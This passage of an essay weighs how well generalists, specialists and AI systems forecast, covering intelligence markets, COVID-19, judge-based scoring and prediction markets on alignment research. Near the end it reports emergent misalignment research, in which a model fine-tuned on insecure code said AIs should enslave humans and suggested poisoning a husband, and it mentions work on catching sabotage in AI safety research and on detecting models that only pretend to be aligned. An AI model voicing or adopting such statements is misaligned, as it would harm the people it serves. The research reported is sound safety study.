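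It is also unclear whether the analysts were specialists on these questions. In a comment on the review, Christian Ruhl, who has written about forecasting in government, notes that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the rouble. Some analysts may have treated the market as a break from their work, but participants chose their own questions, so others may have kept to subjects they knew. Ruhl concludes that nobody can say whether the market reflected expert opinion.

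Secret information sometimes helps. According to the Institute for Progress article, US intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable" from early December 2021 and later "very high". Metaculus users did not give an invasion more than a 50% chance until mid-February. On 18 February, days before the battle for Kyiv, they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city.

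Samotin and colleagues say that the analysts' market was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. Mandel (2019) disputes this in the commentary *Too soon to tell*. Reports rarely state probabilities, so five other analysts had to estimate the probability each report implied. The accuracy of their estimates correlated almost perfectly with the accuracy of their own forecasts (0.98 across the five analysts), so the test may have measured their forecasting ability more than the accuracy of the reports.

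The agencies made little use of either forecasting method. One official told Samotin and colleagues that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market, and its funding ended in 2020. Of the 25 national security professionals they interviewed, 60% blamed bureaucratic politics and 56% said decision-makers had little interest in numerical probabilities.

### Epidemics

COVID-19 let researchers compare specialists' and outsiders' forecasts of the same numbers. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public in April 2020, nearly all in the same week. The team used social media to recruit the experts, who were epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and one virologist. The table gives each group's median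 forecast for the end of 2020. "Numerate" laypeople scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

| Question | Outcome | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

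Experts forecast deaths, the figure that mattered most to the public, only a little more accurately than numerate laypeople, and both groups' forecasts were far too low. The experts' advantage was much larger on infections and fatality rates. The numerate laypeople expected about an eighth of the actual infections and two and a half times the actual UK fatality rate, and these errors largely cancelled out in their forecast of deaths. An outsider can therefore forecast a headline number nearly as accurately as a specialist while being much more wrong about the quantities that determine it.

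Recchia and colleagues also asked each person for a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. A well-calibrated person's ranges would contain three of the four outcomes on average. The experts' ranges contained an average of 1.8, compared with 0.7 for numerate laypeople and 0.5 for all laypeople. When the team pooled each group's ranges by the same method, the experts again did better on every question. The comparison is fair, but the laypeople were survey respondents with no forecasting record, so we can learn little from it about skilled generalists. The infection and fatality outcomes were estimates based on one research team's work.

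*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) tested a crowd's weekly forecasts against those of computer models. A typical crowd forecast combined the judgements of six people, and about half of all participants called themselves experts. The team compared the crowd's scores with those of the median of the other models that research groups had submitted. Forecasts with narrow ranges that contained the outcome got lower scores, which were better.

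Two weeks ahead, the crowd predicted cases better than the models did, with a score 0.89 times theirs (lower is better), but it predicted deaths worse, with a score 1.26 times theirs. People reacted fastest when Germany's cases stopped rising in November 2020, possibly because they knew that the government had announced a partial lockdown. Deaths follow cases after a delay, and a model can calculate that relationship better than a person can guess it. The crowd was also badly overconfident on cases, as the ranges it expected to contain 90% of outcomes contained only 55%.

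Bosse and colleagues also tested each forecast for added signal by checking whether including it improved the models' combined forecast. Adding the crowd improved the forecasts of cases at every horizon from one to four weeks, but mostly made those of deaths worse. One of the team's own models, which calculated deaths from earlier cases, was less accurate than the combined forecast but improved it when added, so here too a forecaster that scored worse alone contributed something the others had missed.

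A British follow-up to the German and Polish study scored experts and non-experts separately, which the earlier study had not done. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024), 90 people, 21 of them self-described experts, forecast cases and deaths over 13 weeks in the summer of 2021. The team took each group's median forecast on the same targets and dates. The table shows each group's score for forecasts two weeks ahead, divided by the score of everyone combined. The logarithmic scale measures errors in proportion to the size of the outcome.

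| Forecast | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, ordinary scale | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Cases, logarithmic scale | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Deaths, ordinary scale | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Deaths, logarithmic scale | 1.29 | 1.06 |

Experts did slightly better on three of the four measures and clearly worse on the fourth, but thirteen weeks of one epidemic wave is too little data to tell which of two such similar groups forecasts better. The two groups combined did better than either alone. This might be because they knew different things, or because the combined crowd was about twice as large, and larger crowds average out more noise whatever their members know.

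*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises these two studies as showing that people forecast cases better than models do, but deaths worse. The British results fit that summary poorly, because on the ordinary scale the people who forecast numbers directly did slightly worse than the models on cases (1.03) and better on deaths (0.89).

The largest comparison of experienced forecasters with specialists covered 217 forecasting problems on infectious disease. Leech and Yagudin found no other study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. The forecasters were more accurate by a small margin, about 3%. Experts who also had forecasting experience did best. The experts had volunteered for a forecasting exercise, so they may have been better at forecasting than most of their colleagues.

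Smaller comparisons have conflicting results. The Institute for Progress article reports that Metaculus users beat a panel of experts at predicting American COVID-19 cases and deaths. The first tally in *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts* had put the experts slightly ahead of Metaculus.

### Researchers forecasting their own trials

Clinical trials should suit forecasters, since researchers register them in advance, state what will count as success, and have run thousands before. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, collected forecasts from 740 people leading trials. Within seven months of registration, they gave probabilities that their own trial would succeed on its main outcome, recruit enough patients and finish on time. Their forecasts were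 too optimistic.

These investigators knew more about their trials than anyone else, but they also had the most reason to be hopeful. The specialists who expected the mouse experiments in cancer research to replicate were also too optimistic. Only 16.7% of the investigators replied, so the sample may not be typical. Benjamin and colleagues compared the forecasts with a flat 50%, and no outsiders answered the same questions, so the study can't show that generalists would have done better, though it does show an error that a base rate could correct.

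### AI systems as generalists

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested language models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models had better Brier scores than the site's human crowd but were still well behind a group of top forecasters, the "experts" of the title. A year earlier, models had struggled to come close to the crowd. Lu's results date from July 2025, and companies have since released several generations of stronger models, so the results are a better guide to how fast the gap was closing than to its current size.

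The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting. In February 2026 the institute published a survey of the LEAP panel, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat top human forecasters on ForecastBench by 2028. Superforecasters expected faster progress on this than any other group in the survey. The panel has repeatedly underestimated AI, so this may happen sooner.

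Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the institute's summary differs greatly from the full report. The company has a commercial interest in the answer. Still, even the summary reports disagreement about how much beating the benchmark would mean, and a survey about 2028 does not measure how well AI forecasts now. In the debate over experts, Warren Hatch of Good Judgment commented that most of the studies in Leech and Yagudin's review include no superforecasters, and he argued for combining superforecasters with experts instead of choosing between them. His first point is correct, and it applies equally to studies that seem to favour generalists.

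Metaculus questions mostly concern events that journalists and analysts already write about. A model's accuracy on them shows that it can weigh published evidence, which is also most of what a human generalist does. Anyone paying for human generalists now has to ask whether they add anything to a model's forecast. But in a research field with few published results, models and human generalists both have little evidence to weigh.

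### Where generalists keep up

Generalists seem to do best when forecasters quickly learn how their forecasts turned out, when there are many past cases to compare with, and when everyone can agree on the outcome. The table shows how well each comparison above meets these conditions.

| Questions | Quick feedback | Many past cases | Clear outcome | More accurate group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World events, 2013–14 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Amateurs, by about 10% like for like |
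| 217 infectious disease problems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Experienced forecasters, by 3% |
| Weekly UK COVID-19 figures, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| UK COVID-19 totals, April 2020 | No | No | Partly | Specialists |
| New nuclear powers | No | No | Yes | Specialists |
| Borders and secession | No | Some | Mostly | Neither |

The pattern is suggestive, but the groups compared differ from row to row. The non-specialists who did badly on COVID-19 in April 2020 were ordinary members of the public, and trained forecasters might have done as well as the specialists. Even where all three conditions hold, the advantage is small. The 2022 tournament on existential risk, in which superforecasters and specialists tied overall, is consistent with this.

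A comparison of people with models also suggests that past cases help forecasters. Bosse and colleagues cite earlier work in which human forecasters beat models on two American flu seasons but did slightly worse on the 2014–15 chikungunya outbreak in the Americas. The forecasters could recall previous flu seasons, but chikungunya had been almost unknown in the region, with no earlier outbreak there for comparison.

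Quick feedback also helps generalists because it lets people who need forecasts identify the good ones. The Institute for Progress article argues that a policymaker usually cannot tell which expert forecasts best, whereas forecasters have public scores. The policymaker therefore chooses between the best forecaster and an average expert, and the forecaster can be more accurate even if the best expert is better than both. Generalists lose this advantage in fields with few scored questions.

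An immature research field usually meets only one of the three conditions, a clear outcome, and it meets that one only when the question is about a particular experiment with a measure chosen beforehand. The questions may also be too technical for generalists. Leech and Yagudin say that in a subject like research mathematics, people without deep training may not understand the question well enough to beat a simple baseline.

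Specialists may not forecast an immature field well. On nuclear weapons, they had dependable knowledge of what causes what, but a field without a paradigm has little such knowledge. Its questions may be more like those on borders, where specialists had no advantage over generalists, though both groups beat the base rate.

Experts with forecasting practice did best on infectious disease, and Leech and Yagudin suggest something similar for machine learning. They are only 40% confident that recruiting competent researchers who enjoy forecasting would be better than relying on generalists. They also see a one in three chance that expertise, basic training and regular practice are enough to match the best forecasters. If they are right, a funder in a young field might gain more from teaching a few willing insiders to forecast than from hiring outsiders, as long as the insiders do not all belong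 to the same school of thought.

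## Forecasting what an expert judge will conclude

Many of the questions a funder most wants answered about a young field have no clear outcome to score forecasts against. For example, no measurement shows whether a research programme rests on a sound idea, or whether a book describes its subject reliably. One solution is for forecasters to predict the verdict that someone the funder trusts will reach after investigating the question.

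### Many forecasts, few verdicts

A good judge has little time, so the organisers collect forecasts on far more claims than the judge can examine. The judge then draws a few claims at random, researches them and gives a verdict on each. Forecasters earn money only for predicting those verdicts well.

Since nobody knows in advance which claims the judge will draw, forecasters earn the most by forecasting honestly on every claim. Suppose the judge will examine one claim in ten. Under the log or Brier score, a forecaster's expected payment on any claim is a tenth of what it would be if the judge were certain to examine it, but the forecast that earns the most is still the probability the forecaster believes. The smaller payment weakens the motive to spend an hour on research, so the organisers should pay ten times as much on the claims the judge draws. The prize money then grows with the number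 of claims, while the judge's hours stay the same.

### The amplification experiment

In 2019 Jacob Lagerros, Ozzie Gooen and colleagues tried this method, which they called amplifying generalist research. Their judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for "epistemic spot checks", in which she investigates some of a book's claims to judge how far to trust it. She took ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One claim was that Britain's legal climate before the Industrial Revolution favoured industry more than continental Europe's did.

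Van Nostrand first spent three minutes on each of the ten claims and gave a range of probabilities for where she expected her confidence to be after ten more hours of research. The forecasters predicted the range she would give after about 45 minutes of research on a claim. She then spent a total of six hours researching eight of the claims, drawn at random.

Nineteen of the forecasters came from a mailing list of people interested in forecasting, many of whom the team had met through the effective altruism movement or forecasting sites. The team then repeated a slightly modified version of the experiment with paid crowdworkers. The first group's average forecast had a base-2 log score of about −0.5, roughly what someone would get by giving a 70% chance to an event that then happened. The crowdworkers' average and Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates both scored about −4, similar to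 giving such an event a 5% chance.

Lagerros, Gooen and colleagues also compared the forecasts' value with their cost. They treated the midpoint of Van Nostrand's final range as the truth and measured how far the forecasts moved her first estimates towards it, giving more weight to claims she had rated as important. The first group provided about 72% as much value per unit of cost as Van Nostrand's own research. Their time cost 20% more than hers, so they must have delivered about 87% of the improvement her research did. By this measure, the crowdworkers' forecasts were further from the truth than her three-minute estimates.

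On these numbers, asking Van Nostrand would have been cheaper, even without counting the organisers' time. But most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim. If cost rises in proportion to the number of forecasters, two people would have cost about 13% as much as she did. The organisers were unsure why the early forecasts helped so much. The first person to forecast was often one of the best, and later forecasters could see the running average and may have followed it.

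### How much the experiment shows

The organisers called the project exploratory and said that the sample was small and no single result was highly robust. Two earlier trials, with about a tenth of the forecasting effort, had predicted Van Nostrand's verdicts poorly. Comparing the two groups is also unfair to the crowdworkers, who put in less effort and did not know who would judge the claims. The first group could read more than ten of Van Nostrand's published evaluations, so some of their advantage may have come from knowing the judge rather than knowing history.

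Van Nostrand's first estimates were also easy to improve on. A score of −4 suggests that her ranges were much too narrow, and the organisers thought that most of the forecasters' contribution may have come from widening them. Widening every range by a fixed amount might have achieved part of the improvement without any forecasters.

A more serious flaw is that Van Nostrand saw some of the forecasters' work before she gave her verdicts. The team removed predictions and opinions from the forecasters' comments but kept their evidence. One forecaster had written that the claim about Britain's legal climate seemed more likely true than not, because the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had strengthened merchants against the crown. Van Nostrand saw only the part about the two events, but it still supported the claim, so the forecasters may have influenced the verdicts they were predicting.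 The edited comments were also the only way the forecasters could have taught her anything. She informally estimated that they saved her up to an hour on some claims and no time on others. She read the predictions only after reaching her verdicts, and she changed none of the verdicts.

Finally, the results depend on the judgment of one person, Van Nostrand. She checked her answers by spending another three hours on each of two claims and rereading her notes on the others a week later. Her answers were consistent, but they could still be wrong.

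The experiment hardly tested the random draw either, because each claim had an 80% chance of selection. Nobody knows whether forecasters would work as hard if that chance were 1%.

### Predicting other forecasters

A group can replace the single judge. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed dividing people with good forecasting records into two independent groups and paying each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Such scores are called "intersubjective" because they compare forecasts with other people's judgements instead of with events. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, from the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, argues that this might lead to the truth because, if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to choose.

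Forecasters rewarded for matching one another can settle on answers other than the most careful one. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if their answers match. All three could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster always does the serious modelling, they can win only by giving the careful answer too.

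This argument assumes that everyone who does the work will reach the same answer. In a field with rival schools, two diligent people may disagree, so a forecaster would do best to guess which school most of the other group belongs to.

The same problem arises whenever a forecaster expects the others to be biased. In the authors' model, forecasters care partly about the truth, with weight α, and partly about the prize for matching the others, with weight π. Their best forecast is then

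(α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

If a forecaster's own estimate is 10, they expect the others to say 20, and the prize matters four times as much to them as the truth does, they will say 18. A bigger prize buys more effort, but it also pulls forecasts further towards any error that people expect the others to make. Forecasters also gain nothing from a fact the other group won't find. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams find most facts. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding one, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

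### Tests of reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned each person to one of three ways of winning a $100 prize. They also added a group of 17 superforecasters, whom they scored on the real outcomes. The table gives the median error in each group, on a scale where the average person in the random-draw group scores zero and lower is better.

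| How people could win the prize | Error of central forecast | Error of whole range | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Closeness to the real outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters, closeness to the real outcome | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

People who were paid to match the superforecasters' forecasts were about as accurate as people who were paid for being right, though slightly less accurate when the whole range of the forecast was scored. Both groups were more accurate than people paid by random draw. This gives the method only limited support, because the superforecasters expected to be scored against real events, which kept their forecasts close to the truth. On a question that never resolves, each group can only try to match the other's forecasts.

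The second test was of this kind. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many American COVID-19 deaths each of 13 policies would prevent that year. Nobody could check the answers, since the government was not going to try each policy separately. The teams had no contact with each other, yet they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83.

The one forecast that could be checked was too low, which shows that agreement between the teams proves little. Their combined median was 280,000 deaths in 2020 with no change of policy, and the true number was about 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and there had been almost 317,000 by late September. Both teams drew on published epidemiological models, so some of their agreement about policies may have come from shared sources. They ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective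 single policy. Several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders, though the real ones were often less strict. Of the 19 participants who answered a survey afterwards, seven admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs.

Intersubjective scores may be more useful for identifying good forecasters quickly. A member of the original Good Judgment Project writes in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* that it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate people from lucky ones, and that comparing forecasters with one another could make this faster. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, also proposes using such scores to reward good explanations and good questions.

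But a high score for predicting other people's judgments may only show that a person thinks like the rest of the group. In the 2022 existential risk tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. This is weak evidence that the low estimates were right, because the estimates bore almost no relation to short-run accuracy, and people with typical views should find it easier to predict the group.

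### The mistake in the LEAP report

LEAP, the institute's monthly panel, uses a version of this method for questions that have no agreed measure. Its first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-winning novels and does years of research in days or weeks. Panelists then forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

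The blogger titotal shows in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the report mixed up three questions. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and a 90% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. For the third question, suppose also that the panel has 57 members, and the expert expects 49 of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't.

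| Question | This expert's best answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is the panel to choose "rapid"? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 37% |

The last figure, which titotal gives as 35%, is a weighted average of the two possible votes, which is the best answer when the score is the squared error. The survey asked the third question, a footnote described the second, and the main text reported the answers as if they were about the first. An expert who felt sure progress would be moderate could still have answered 23% if they expected a divided panel.

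It is unclear which question people thought they were answering. The wording ran to three and a half pages, and the median expert spent only 44 minutes on each survey of five or six questions. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread it. The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the design, arguing that researchers can score a forecast of a vote but not a belief about how fast progress has been. It also argued that the error did not affect the report's main findings, and titotal agrees that a problem with one question out of 18 does not undermine the rest. titotal suggests asking people directly for their own probability, then adding a scorable question about the panel.

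The LEAP panel still settles some of its own questions. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80%. The answer is at least a probability, but it still combines a view of AI with a view of the panel. The forecasters are also the judges, so they are partly predicting their own later votes.

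### When an echo is useful

All these methods reward people for predicting what an insider or a group will conclude, so perfectly accurate forecasts would only repeat that conclusion. In the regression test for added signal, these forecasts would add nothing once the judge's verdict was known. Whether this matters depends on what the funder would have done without the forecasts.

If the funder would have followed the judge anyway, forecasting her conclusions can save her time. At Van Nostrand's pace, 100 claims would take 75 hours. She could judge ten at random in seven and a half hours and leave the other 90 to the forecasters. Comparing her ten verdicts with their forecasts would show how well they predict her, and so how far the funder can rely on the rest. Forecasters who spend an hour on a claim can also improve on the judge's three-minute opinion, even if they can't improve on her considered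 one.

The savings may be smallest on the claims that matter most. The experiment's organisers give the example of an investor who turns down 99 startups out of 100. A crowd that always predicts a refusal will be right 99 times, but most of the profit comes from the one investment it missed. A funder looking for unusual research ideas faces a similar problem.

The effect of a judge's errors depends on the kind of error. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that a claim is true, and the judge gets 70% of claims right, with random errors. The chance that the judge will call the claim true is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%, so the forecaster should announce that number. A reader who takes it as the probability that the claim is true will be far too doubtful, but the forecast still reflects the forecaster's own knowledge. If the judge then calls the claim false, the forecast will count as a miss,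 even though someone who knew all these numbers should still think the claim 79% likely to be true.

A predictable error by the judge is worse. If the judge belongs to a school that always rejects claims of this type, forecasters who know this will give a probability near zero, whatever they believe about the claim itself. More skilful forecasters will reproduce the bias more closely, and their high scores will make the biased verdict look well supported. In the earlier example, a physicist and a chemist disagreed about whether a helium atom is a molecule. A crowd could have predicted either verdict almost perfectly, and the funder would have learned only whom the organisers had picked as judge.

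Van Nostrand's claims were about history, where a careful reader can usually check a judge against the sources. In an immature field, there are fewer ways to check a judge, and different schools of thought may not accept the same one. Prediction markets that pay out on the opinions of alignment researchers have this problem. Using several judges helps only if they come from different schools. Karger and colleagues describe a proposal by Scoblic and colleagues to identify the main schools (four, in their example of policy towards China) and ask forecasters to predict what each would say. A funder would then see where the schools disagree, instead of an average that might represent none of them.

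Lagerros, Gooen and colleagues suggest asking forecasters for two numbers, one for the verdict they expect from the judge and one for their own belief. Someone who predicts the judge well and still disagrees probably understands the judge's reasoning and has some reason to reject it. Organisers can't use the verdict to score the second number, so they can't pay people for getting it right, but a funder could use that number to decide which claims to send to a second judge.

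## Forecasts about AI alignment research

Very few forecasts of alignment research results have been scored. The record consists of a few play-money markets, one informal survey, a handful of alignment questions from the set of paired research ideas on which specialists did no better than chance, and a benchmark on which every forecaster was an AI system. There seems to be no published test that scores generalists and alignment researchers on the same alignment questions. The record does give some evidence about whether alignment questions can be resolved fairly and how well researchers predict results in their own field.

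### Markets on research programmes

In 2022 John Wentworth, the independent researcher who calls alignment pre-paradigmatic, looked for forecasts that would help him decide what to work on. Forecasting sites had many questions about when AI would reach some level of ability, but almost none about alignment research. He wanted to know, for example, which recent interpretability papers (studies of how neural networks work inside) would look correct and valuable a year or two later. No measurement settles such questions, so he suggested that researchers write them down, promise to give their own best answers in a few years, and open a prediction market on each. Forecasters would then be predicting the researchers' later judgments, which carries risks.

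Wentworth thought good questions were scarcer than good forecasters. An employee of Manifold, a site where people bet play money, agreed and added that writing a really good question often takes deep knowledge of the subject. Someone who works in a young field probably has to choose the questions that generalists can then answer.

A user named tailcalled took up the suggestion and opened markets on four research programmes. In each, traders bet on whether tailcalled would think, by 20 October 2026, that the programme had achieved something important. One was Wentworth's programme, which is founded on the idea that simple "natural abstractions" may describe the world well and that any learning system will end up using them. tailcalled wrote in the rules of Manifold's *Will tailcalled think that the Natural Abstractions alignment research program has achieved* that they would probably ask respected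 researchers, such as Wentworth, for advice unless the answer was obvious. The programme's founder could therefore have advised on whether it had succeeded.

Another user, tailcalled, saw that all four questions depended on how many important results the whole field would produce in four years. tailcalled did not know the field's history well enough to estimate a base rate, so guessed the chance of a finding in each branch of the four programmes and added the guesses up to 2.2 findings. Spread evenly, that is 0.55 per programme, which gives each programme a 42% chance (1 − e^(−0.55)) of at least one finding. For a programme with no findings after two years, the same rate gives about a 25% chance in the remaining time.

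In September 2024, with two years left, the natural abstractions market had 29 traders and stood at 27%, almost the number implied by the judge's own rough guess. The match may be a coincidence, because tailcalled already thought in 2022 that this programme had stalled, but nothing in the price suggests that the traders knew something tailcalled did not.

In the comments, one trader offered to bet as much as 50,000 mana against the programme, but wanted to talk to tailcalled first about "their current feelings on this". That is sensible preparation for a bet on one person's opinion, but it adds no information about natural abstractions. Another trader noticed that some of the programme's new work resembled the renormalization group, a method physicists use to derive large-scale behaviour from small-scale behaviour, and suspected that the work's author did not know the physics. tailcalled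 doubted that the method would carry over, because it requires knowing the underlying mechanism. The second trader did contribute outside knowledge, but it came from familiarity with physics rather than skill at forecasting.

### The Superalignment markets

OpenAI announced its Superalignment project in July 2023, which aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024. Two Manifold markets on the project attracted more traders than the one on natural abstractions.

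Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* would resolve yes if the project produced an advance about as important to alignment as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was to deep learning. The creator's examples included finding the part of GPT-3 that does addition and editing it to introduce a specific error, detecting a language model that only pretends to be aligned, and "Solve polysemanticity". The creator would also accept other advances that seemed big enough on an "I know it when I see it" basis, and promised not to bet. The market would resolve no if the team dissolved or significantly reorganised first.

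Manifold's *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* left the verdict to Yudkowsky, an alignment researcher well known for his pessimism.

| Question | Traders | Mana traded | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment breakthrough before 2027 | 163 | 38,000 | Market's creator | No, 17 May 2024 |
| Superalignment success by July 2027 | 108 | 54,000 | Yudkowsky | No, 20 May 2024 |
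| Important result from natural abstractions by October 2026 | 29 | 6,192 | tailcalled | 27% in September 2024 |

Both Superalignment markets closed because the team broke up, without anyone assessing its research. A trader who admired the team's ideas lost to one who expected OpenAI to lose interest in them, a forecast that could have been made well without knowing any machine learning. If a corporate research team has a 20% chance of dissolving or reorganising each year, that alone gives a 54% chance of a "no" over the three and a half years between the announcement and the end of 2026. Generalists have experience with questions about organisations, so they may have had an advantage here, but a funder could not have learned from these markets whether the research was any good.

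Traders in the Yudkowsky market also argued over its rules. One asked whether the "core technical challenges" were the ones Yudkowsky saw or the ones OpenAI saw, and the creator chose Yudkowsky's. The trader then suggested that the market might already resolve "no", because OpenAI was working on the problems as it saw them, and the rules covered a team that pursued a "separate research direction" unlikely to solve alignment. The creator refused, saying the clause was meant for a team that stopped working on alignment. The creator eventually closed the market based on something Yudkowsky had retweeted. One trader had written that no other uncertain market deserved a lower price. If that trader was right, a correct forecast mostly showed familiarity with Yudkowsky's opinions.

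### "Solve polysemanticity"

One of the example breakthroughs shows how a field can change after a forecasting question about it is written. A neuron in a neural network is a unit that outputs a single number. Researchers had noticed that many neurons respond to unrelated things, a property they called polysemanticity. The most famous example, in an image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was "superposition", the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If so, researchers must first separate the concepts, usually by training a second model to approximate the network. In 2023, solving polysemanticity meant finding a reliable way to do that.

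In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons mix unrelated meanings much less than people thought. Cammarata had helped to find the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, but now calls that a misreading. Cammarata estimates that in one open language model about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting strong positive and strong negative outputs separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many neurons that appear to mix meanings turn out to have one meaning that expanded to include related ones. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself".

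The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that most neurons have a single role or one that greatly outweighs the others, though some really are polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They measured what each neuron contributes to the model's output, whereas earlier researchers had mostly looked at what makes it fire. One neuron they describe adds the word "John" in response to both a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and a question about who wrote one of the Gospels. That neuron is polysemantic if judged by the texts that make it fire, but has one clear job if judged by its output.

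The matter isn't settled. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger models need many more neurons for each word or word fragment they process. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 and the smallest about 14,000. The team has not yet published its test of the 90% figure.

If a market on whether anyone would solve polysemanticity by the end of 2026 had stayed open, its price would have depended at least as much on guesses about the judge as on beliefs about neurons. The judge could now answer yes, because people can read most neurons, or no, because nobody solved the problem and the problem was partly misconceived. In 2023, one trader might have given a 10% chance that neurons would prove mostly readable, and another 80%. If both expected a judge to declare the problem "solved" 10% of the time if neurons proved readable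 and 5% of the time if they didn't, their prices would be 5.5% and 9%. The prices would barely reflect their sharp disagreement about the science. If both instead expected a judge to say "solved" half the time when neurons proved readable, their prices would be 9.5% and 41%.

A forecasting question about a direct measurement would have kept its meaning whether or not superposition was right. For example, Tigges and colleagues wrote a short description of each neuron and gave it to a second model, which used it to distinguish, with 95% accuracy, passages that make the neuron fire from random text. Someone in 2023 could have asked what that accuracy would be for a random sample of neurons in 2026. But they would have had to think of testing neurons directly when much of the field had given up on them.

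### A result that surprised its discoverers

The best-known case of insiders failing to foresee an alignment result is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues found it. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then said that AIs should enslave humans and suggested muffins laced with antifreeze as a way to get rid of a husband. Betley called it "a totally accidental finding". The researchers had been studying whether models can describe their own behaviour, and they looked further only after the model rated its own alignment 40 out of 100.

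In 80,000 Hours' 2026 interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes a small survey in which his team asked people to predict the result without telling them that anyone had found it. They did not expect it, and Evans knows of no theory that had predicted it. His team was surprised again when it trained a model to answer with nineteenth-century bird names that are no longer used, and the model began to behave as if it were living in that century.

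These surprises are poor evidence of how often insiders are wrong, because people only think of surveying colleagues after finding something odd. To estimate how well insiders forecast, researchers would have to record predictions for a series of experiments before running them. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) collected such predictions for six of ten AI safety experiments.

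Hindsight also makes insiders look like better forecasters than they were. Some people in the field have since said that they would have expected something like emergent misalignment years ago, because they thought training would generalise in strange ways that nobody could foresee. That view may be sound, but it is not a forecast of this result. Someone who assigns 1% to each of a hundred strange outcomes gets a log score of −4.6 whichever one happens.

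### Whether the result held up

A forecaster in early 2025 could also have been asked whether the finding would replicate, but the answer depends on how that question is worded. The original team reported that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 5.9% of answers to a larger set of 48. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the team chose the eight questions afterwards, because they showed interesting behaviour, but fixed the 48 in advance.

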